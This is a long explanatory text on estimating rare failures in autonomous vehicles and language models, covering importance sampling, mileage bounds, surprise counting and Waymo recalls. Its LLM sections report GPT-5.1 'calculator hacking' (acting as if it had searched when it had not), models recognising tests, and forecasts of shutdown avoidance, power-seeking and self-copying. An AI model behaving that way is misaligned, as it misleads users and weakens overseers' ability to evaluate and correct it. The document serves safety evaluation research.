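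### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing shows how a system could fail but not how often it will. Engineers can estimate the frequency with *importance sampling*, in which they simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. In the form given by *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the estimate is

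P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) · P(crash | xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, and xᵢ is the situation in run i. P(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. The weight W(x) corrects for the difference between them. If engineers make a situation 1,000 times more likely in the test than in real traffic, each run of it counts for a thousandth as much.

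Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the taxi in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the taxi hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases. The true collision rate is then one in a million. The engineers make the pedestrian step out in half of the test runs, so each of these runs has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. In 1,000 runs, they can expect 500 pedestrians and 50 collisions, which gives

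50 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000001

This is the correct rate. With random sampling, they would need about 50 million runs to see 50 collisions.

Statisticians call this estimate *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests would be correct. The estimate from a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the taxi also crashes whenever a lorry ahead drops its load, which happens once in 200,000 encounters. The true crash rate is then six in a million. The engineers haven't thought of falling loads, so the simulator produces them only at their natural frequency, and 99.5% of tests with 1,000 runs will contain none. The engineers will typically estimate a rate of about one in a million, a sixth of the true rate.

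About one test in 400 will contain a falling load in a run without a pedestrian. That run has a weight of about 2, because the test halves the share of runs without pedestrians, and it raises that test's estimate to about one crash in 500 encounters. The average estimate over all tests is still correct, but hardly any individual test comes close to it. Importance sampling works well only if the engineers already know roughly which situations are dangerous, or have a search program that can find them.

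Long scenarios are harder still. The other driver makes a decision at every step, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all the steps. If the ratio is one half at each of 20 steps, the weight is about one in a million. A few runs with much larger weights can then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng explain that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests of this kind have covered only simple scenarios. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes how to limit the problem by changing the behaviour of one vehicle and leaving the others driving naturally.

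Developers might use the same idea on real roads. ISO 21448 lets them choose test routes by how critical the conditions are, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) suggests that importance sampling could help quantify how much testing this saves.

### Dense reinforcement learning and generated traffic

A search program could learn which dangerous situations to simulate, but the curse of rarity affects its training too. If one moment in a million is informative, the rest mostly add noise to the training signal. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how Feng, Liu and their colleagues addressed this with *dense reinforcement learning*. They stripped the training data of the long stretches in which everyone drives as expected and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver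 running a red light.

Liu and Feng had already given a mathematical argument for this approach. If ordinary moments contribute nothing to the learning signal on average, removing them leaves the average unchanged and cannot increase the variance. If individual signals are also typically as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones, and one moment in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. The difficult part is deciding which moments are critical. They must include more than crashes, because the program also has to learn from near misses.

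The University of Michigan reported in 2023 that the method reduced the test miles required by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, but its headline put the saving in time and cost at a factor of only 1,000. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000. These figures are for estimating a crash rate in the traffic that the simulator models, so they do not mean that engineers will find unknown failures that much faster.

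The Michigan team also tested a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Using a real car and road surface removes some of the doubt about simulated physics, but the other drivers were still simulated.

TeraSim, from the same university, can add many kinds of hazards to ordinary traffic, each with a trigger, a resulting behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver less than 20 metres behind a car that is travelling at least 5 m/s slower may fail to brake. The simulator can also close a lane, and the simulated drivers will change their routes and form a queue without an engineer scripting these responses. Sun and colleagues present this as a way to uncover unknown unsafe events, which is fair for new combinations of events, but somebody wrote each trigger and behaviour beforehand.

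*World models* learn from recordings to generate video of a drive, including the other road users, without needing such rules. GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, for example, generates driving scenes from video, text and driving commands. Sun and colleagues judged in March 2025 that videos from these models looked realistic but often showed implausible behaviour and vehicle physics, and that the errors increased as a simulation went on. A crash in such a video may therefore come from an error in the world model rather than in the driving software under test.

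### What the simulation leaves out

A search can find only failures that its parameters can express. Warner and colleagues varied the perceived position of one vehicle, so their search could not have found a truck that ignores a police officer's signal. A simulator that gives the planning software a list of objects produces no camera image, so it can't reproduce low sun washing out a pedestrian in the image. Engineers could add a parameter for missed pedestrians, but they would have to think of it and estimate how often the system misses pedestrians.

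The score guides the search only toward failures that affect it. If the score is the distance to the nearest vehicle, a driverless taxi that stops safely in front of a fire station and traps the fire engines inside scores well. Lee and colleagues didn't distinguish between mild and severe failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a score that combines severity with likelihood, which helps engineers rank failures they have already defined.

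The simulated sensor errors can be misleading too. Warner and colleagues drew them from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that grows with distance. At 50 metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. They treat this as the worst performance a sensor's specification permits, so they expect a real sensor that meets the specification to do at least as well. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring every sensor, but it accounts for the size of the errors better than their pattern. The search scores the error at each moment separately, so an error that stays in the same direction for three seconds looks extremely unlikely. A reflection or a badly aligned camera could easily cause such an error in practice.

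*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that importance sampling and similar methods typically require validated simulation models. It also cites calls for a firmer statistical basis for judging when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how faithful a simulator is. Engineers would ideally validate a simulated failure by reproducing it on the real vehicle, but Warner and colleagues reproduced theirs only in further simulations. For ACAS X, the main outside confirmation was that the developers recognized the three-aircraft problem.

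### Replaying conversations with a new model

Developers of language models can check their simulations against reality more easily, because millions of people use each model soon after its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of past conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Nobody has to invent parameters, because users have already supplied the situations.

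An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other programs count the known kinds. After release, the researchers repeat the counts on real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during this period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, which they call "calculator hacking". When they later applied the audit to a replay for GPT-5.1, it detected the behaviour, and they conclude that it would have detected it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the test was retrospective.

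Researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The predicted rate was below roughly 3 per 100,000, the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new behaviour, so the replay might well have missed calculator hacking if it had first appeared in GPT-5.4.

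Most predictions were much closer, generally within a factor of two to five. Across the releases, in 84% of cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. For the types of prohibited content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful where rates changed substantially, which is when developers most need a warning.

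Although the replay used real users' messages, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real service, and less from changes in what users asked for. Williams and colleagues calculate that a perfect copy of the service would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 to a factor of about 2.5.

Replaying real messages avoids one weakness of artificial tests, which is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

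Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only network services. When a judge compared real and simulated runs in pairs, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the simulator lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6%. However, the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so it may have missed the same details that the simulator got wrong.

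Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates still give a rough idea of the risks. On its alignment blog, OpenAI warns that old public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current private ones.

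Replay is also unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and the audit could still miss it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling. They acknowledge that this could still miss failures caused by a new ability, because users' old messages may never prompt the model to use it.

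## What test results say about failures not yet seen

Tests also provide evidence about failures that have not happened. If a fleet drives ten million miles without killing anyone, a short calculation gives the highest fatality rate that is still plausible. If the test drivers encounter surprises, a second calculation estimates how many future surprises will be of a new kind. Neither calculation requires guessing what the unseen failures are.

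### What failure-free miles prove

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

The higher F is, the less likely a long run without a fatality becomes. An engineer can therefore look for the value of F at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives Fn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

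F ≈ 3/n

After 3 million miles of testing without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fatality rate is one death per million miles. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of tests of that length would include at least one death. The bound covers failures that nobody thought of, because it depends only on whether anyone died, whatever the cause.

*Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with no deaths. By the same formula, that record could rule out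 only rates above about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

The 275 million miles are a best case. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more ambitious claims, and for injuries and crashes, which are more frequent:

| Claim to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
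|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A company can learn a lot about its cars' crash rate from a few million miles of driving, but almost nothing about their fatality rate. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, demonstrating the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

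*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a reply to popular readings of the RAND report, argues that testing should aim to show that a car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver. People license teenagers after a basic test because they presume that those teenagers will drive about as well as others their age. A weaker claim does need fewer miles, since 27.5 million without a death would be enough to show a death rate no more than ten times the human one. But someone then has to accept a possible tenfold risk, and a new driving system has no large group of similar drivers whose record could make that risk seem unlikely.

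A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the RAND calculation uses only 100 cars, and suggested 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year. That fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released its product. Mileage is a much more practical way to confirm a low fatality rate after release than before.

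### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers had reached this conclusion about aircraft more than twenty years earlier. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

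In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure if they ran ten copies, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

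Testers normally fix the bugs they find, so they could use a *reliability growth model* to extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

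Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also introduce a new, possibly worse fault, which engineers can rule out only by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

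Other writers have said that the 1993 paper sets a fixed limit on the software reliability anyone can validate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having proposed one. The reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. For instance, faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then have to ask whether they can trust the simulator and the program that judges each result.

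Safety standards have not resolved the difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, but that another part of the standard states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very hard.

### When the software or the roads change

The 3/n bound assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same during and after the test. Safety engineers discussed this assumption in December 2025 on the mailing list mentioned above. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the RAND paper dated. He argued that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the cars' operating environment could invalidate the earlier experience.

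Suppose a fleet has 4,488 robotaxis, as many as Waymo's two recalls covered, and each drives eight hours a day at 25 miles per hour (invented figures). The fleet covers about 6.3 million miles a week. If each weekly update made all earlier miles useless as evidence, the company could never show that its death rate was below about 48 per 100 million miles, which is 44 times the human rate. Most updates change much less than that, so some of the old evidence still counts, but it is hard to decide how much.

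Similarly, a company can't rely on its fleet's overall record when the fleet moves to different roads, such as those of a rainier city. If only 1% of 275 million test miles were in heavy rain, the company has just 2.75 million miles of evidence about those conditions. With no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate in heavy rain is 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the overall bound.

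Koopman also objects to the human baseline because it varies with many factors. A company could compare its cars' performance in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. The baseline also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock give 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles for 1994, well above the 2013 figure.

Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, disagreed that the paper was dated, because its questions and calculations had not changed. He was more disappointed that it cited neither of the 1993 papers. His position is compatible with Koopman's, since the arithmetic is still correct and most of Koopman's points make a given number of miles weaker evidence than the formula implies. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agreed that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but he considers the calculation a useful check on overoptimistic claims. A company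 that doesn't have enough miles to support its claim under that assumption certainly doesn't have enough without it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini has a different objection, that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Every developer of a driverless car takes many precautions, so engineers already have some confidence in the car before its first test drive. Strigini and his colleagues ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

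Engineers can use *Bayesian inference*, a method of updating a probability when new evidence arrives, to estimate the risk of failures that tests have not yet shown. It usually requires them to state how likely they consider every possible fatality rate, which hardly anyone can do honestly. If they choose a convenient curve instead, its shape may imply more confidence than they have. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the view that claims about reliability are rarely certain and will continue to depend partly on expert judgement. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, experts state only the part of their belief that they can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the claim.

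Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. They want to claim that it is no higher than the human rate. Call their initial confidence θ, the lower rate ε and the human rate p. In the least favourable case that fits their belief, the true rate is exactly ε if they are right, and only just above p if they are wrong. A car just above p is the kind of unsafe car that is most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a death, their confidence in the claim is then at least

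θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

With the RAND figure for p, this gives:

| Initial confidence | After 10 million miles | After 100 million | After 275 million | Miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 99.3% | 76 million |
| 50% | 52.5% | 72.7% | 93.7% | 300 million |
| 10% | 10.9% | 22.9% | 62.3% | 524 million |

A company that begins with 90% confidence needs far fewer miles than the RAND calculation requires. But ten million miles, a large test programme, barely changes anyone's confidence. Strigini reports the same result for airliners, where flights before certification added almost nothing to what engineers could already claim.

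The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence. With identical cars, an overconfident team could need 76 million test miles and a cautious one 300 million. Engineers who start at 90% confidence would have to base that figure on design reviews, simulations and hazard analyses, which by definition omit novel failure modes. The method at least makes them state how much of their final confidence they had before the test, so that others can challenge it.

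### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

How much it helps to fix the failures that test drivers encounter depends on how the remaining risk is distributed. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two vehicles that meet unsafe surprises equally often. One vehicle's surprises are all of a few kinds, while the other's are of a great many rarer kinds. The example below has the same structure, with all distances divided by 100.

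| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Frequency of all surprises together | Once per 10,000 miles | Once per 10,000 miles |
| Chance that a given kind does not appear in 10 million miles | e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005% | e^(−0.01) ≈ 99% |
| Kinds found in 10 million miles | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
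| Frequency of surprises after perfect fixes | Practically zero | Once per 10,100 miles |

Vehicle B's engineers have fixed nearly ten times as many problems, each one perfectly and the first time it appeared, yet 99% of the original risk remains. Another 10 million miles would remove only about 1% more. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warns that a heavy tail could therefore make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure that occurs.

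Real vehicles probably fall between the two. Suppose half of a vehicle's surprises come from 50 kinds like those of vehicle A and half from 50,000 kinds like those of vehicle B. In the first 10 million miles, the engineers halve the frequency of surprises, from once per 10,000 miles to about once per 20,200. In the next 10 million, the frequency falls only to about once per 20,400. Someone who extrapolated from the first 10 million miles would expect a much safer vehicle.

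Assuming that fixes work perfectly is also optimistic. Koopman's 2026 *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites an article about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior harder to remove, because engineers have to work out which training data will change it.

The arithmetic does not show that real roads resemble vehicle B. In his 2018 talk, Koopman put a question mark after the heading that described the real world as heavy-tailed. A company can investigate this with its own test logs.

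### Counting the surprises seen once

Testers can tell vehicles A and B apart by counting repeated surprises, but not by the overall rate, because both meet a surprise every 10,000 miles before any fixes. In 10 million miles, each vehicle meets about 1,000 surprises. Vehicle A meets the same 100 kinds about ten times each. For vehicle B, about 990 of the surprises are of kinds that appear only once, and about five kinds appear twice.

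The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this pattern:

share of future surprises that will be new ≈ surprises seen exactly once / all surprises seen

For vehicle B, this gives 990 / 1,000 = 99%, which is the share of risk that the engineers have not found. For vehicle A, it will almost always give 0 / 1,000 = 0%. The true share is about 0.005%, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the engineers have found all the risk.

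The estimate works because of a simple relationship. If a kind of surprise occurs λ times per mile, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n miles is λn · e^(−λn). The chance of not seeing it at all is e^(−λn), and in that case it adds λ to the frequency of future surprises. The first quantity is therefore n times the average contribution from missing the kind altogether. Adding up all the kinds gives

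frequency of new surprises ≈ surprises seen exactly once / n

For vehicle B, the estimate is 990 / 10 million, or one new surprise per 10,100 miles. Like the capture-recapture calculation for hazard lists, this method uses the pattern of repeats to estimate how much is missing, but it requires only one log.

Engineers can also tell the two vehicles apart early by counting the kinds of surprise that have occurred only once. After one million miles, each vehicle will have had about 100 surprises. About 37 of vehicle A's will be of a kind seen only once, compared with practically all of vehicle B's.

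Testers have to keep logging a situation even after a perfect fix stops the vehicle from failing in it, because the situation still occurs on the road. If they stop recording each kind of situation once they have fixed it, every kind will appear in the log exactly once and the estimate will be 100% for both vehicles.

The estimate of unknown risk also depends on how incidents are sorted into kinds. One engineer might file three incidents under "pedestrian in an unusual costume", while another files them separately as a mirrored suit, an inflatable dinosaur and a mascot's head. The second engineer will estimate more unknown risk from the same incidents, because they count as three kinds seen once each instead of one kind seen three times. A team should therefore decide on its categories before it looks at the result. A sensible rule is to group incidents that the same fix would resolve.

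### The arrival of surprises as a release criterion

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes that developers track how often surprises occur and release a vehicle only when the rate is acceptably low. It defines a surprise as a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the developers didn't know about. Ordinary software bugs don't count, because the developers knew what the software should do but made a mistake. The idea comes from reliability growth models, which Butler and Finelli found could not prove a rate of one failure in a billion. Tracking surprises has a more modest aim, which is to find out whether they are still frequent.

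One source of data is the *disengagement*, when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Many disengagements have causes the developers already understand, so an analyst has to examine each one to find the surprises. Near misses and odd but harmless behaviour also matter, because ignoring them reduces the number of recorded surprises without making the vehicle safer.

A falling rate usually means that the product is maturing. A rising rate could mean that an update has made the software worse or that the world has changed, and either would be a reason to re-examine the operational design domain. The 3/n bound also applies to new kinds of surprise if testers have met none in the last n miles. For example, a million miles without one would show, with 95% confidence, that new kinds arrive no more than about three times per million miles.

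To decide what rate of surprises is acceptable, developers also need to know how often a surprise leads to harm. Suppose vehicle B meets a new surprise every 10,100 miles after testing, and one in 1,000 of these (an invented figure) kills someone. The vehicle would then cause about 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate. To match human drivers, it could have a fatal outcome in only about one in 9,000 new surprises. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* therefore recommends both a low rate of surprises and a good record of recognising that something has gone wrong and responding safely.

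The number of surprises also grows with the fleet. One every 10,100 miles may seem rare to a test team with 20 cars, but the 4,488 robotaxis in the earlier example would drive about 900,000 miles a day and meet nearly 90, almost all of them new. When driverless fleets were still small, Squair (2018) argued in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* that if surprises have a heavy tail, the rare ones will become visible when a company puts many more vehicles on the road. Koopman now sees this happening as robotaxi companies expand, and adds that new cities bring further edge cases. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't account for these new cases, because it applies only to driving like that in the log.

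### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models face an even larger jump in scale between testing and deployment. A safety test may contain a few thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, present a way to extrapolate from a small test in which the unwanted behaviour never occurs.

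A model can give different replies to the same query, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so a single refusal gives little information. The elicitation probability shows how close the model is to complying. Small probabilities can also add up across many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

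The researchers measure the elicitation probability of each test query and convert the ten highest into scores, using the formula −log(−log p) for a probability p. They fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of how rare queries with such scores are, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values of many distributions behave alike.

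In a simplified example with invented numbers, the elicitation probability is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 replies, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who saw no failures among 1,000 queries would therefore have good reason to worry about a larger release.

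Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They treated small samples as the test and checked the resulting forecasts against much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. Underestimating the danger is the worse error in a safety test, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

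Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave the model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a company might write for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to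 such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to real deployments, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the trend holds that far. The test queries also came from the same source as the later queries, whereas real attackers change their approach when a request fails.

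For novel failure modes, the method's most important limit is that it can forecast only behaviour that developers have already named. To measure an elicitation probability, someone first has to write a check for whether a reply shows the behaviour. Engineers could have used the method to forecast the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 only if someone had thought to check for it before the model's release.

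## Failures that appeared after release

Failures in service are the hardest test of a hazard analysis, but outsiders can rarely compare the two because most companies keep their analyses private. The software's behaviour gives some clues. If a car slows down for flood water, its developers probably considered floods. Recalls also help, because a manufacturer must describe the defect, its history and the remedy to NHTSA. Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and together they show fairly well what its engineers had and had not foreseen, and how often the first fix failed.

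### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after one of the company's cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. In the document that opened the case, *Investigation* PE25013, the agency judged that similar incidents had very probably happened before, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

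Waymo's engineers traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

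The engineers had evidently foreseen the need for both rules, waiting for a stopped school bus and keeping out of the way of a moving one. They did not foresee that a change to the prediction software would make the car apply the second rule when it should have applied the first. Waymo doesn't explain in its report why tests before the release failed to reveal this, although a stopped school bus is an obvious scenario to repeat after an update.

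In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the district wanted them kept away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until Waymo could ensure they would obey the law.

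The best-documented incident after the fix took place in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car with nobody aboard was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

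In this failure, unlike the one in the recall, the car stayed stopped until a person gave it false information. Waymo had foreseen that its software might be unsure about a bus and had arranged for it to ask a person, but this worked only if the person answered correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it didn't explain the wrong answer in its preliminary report.

Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. People often break this law, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers is less surprising than it may sound. The comparison also sets a low standard for a car whose software had a specific rule for the situation.

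On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives local counts of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's total is not public. Opening a query does not mean that the agency has found the fix inadequate.

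The fact that most of the incidents happened after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before Waymo completed the fix and 30 in the following year (invented figures). Most of the incidents would then have happened after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell by three quarters. The rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet grew, while the drop per school day would have been smaller because of the summer holidays.

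Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where the bus in the January incident carried cameras to record passing vehicles. However, the period includes the summer, when fewer school buses run, and an incident leads to a citation only if somebody reports it and the police act. Most likely, the first fix was incomplete and later changes helped, but NHTSA has not published the incident dates needed to check this.

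### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had foreseen that a traffic light could fail, and its cars treat an intersection with a failed light as an all-way stop. But many of them stopped and stayed where they were, as they do when a situation is unclear.

A car in this state normally contacts a remote operator, but the operators were overloaded. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31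 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

An invented example shows how quickly remote support can be overwhelmed. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours, which is about three requests a minute, and the operators can answer ten a minute. If a power cut makes each car ask every 20 minutes, 40 requests arrive per minute and 30 of them go unanswered. After five minutes, well over a hundred cars are stopped in the road. An analyst who considered only one car at one intersection with its traffic lights out would find the car's behaviour acceptable.

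In an interview for Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Phil Koopman pointed out that if 98% of cars cope with an outage, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at the same time. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark intersections, but their reactions vary more than those of cars with the same software, which tend to react the same way. The outage was therefore a *common-cause failure* of the fleet, like heavy rain that makes two sensors fail together in a fault tree.

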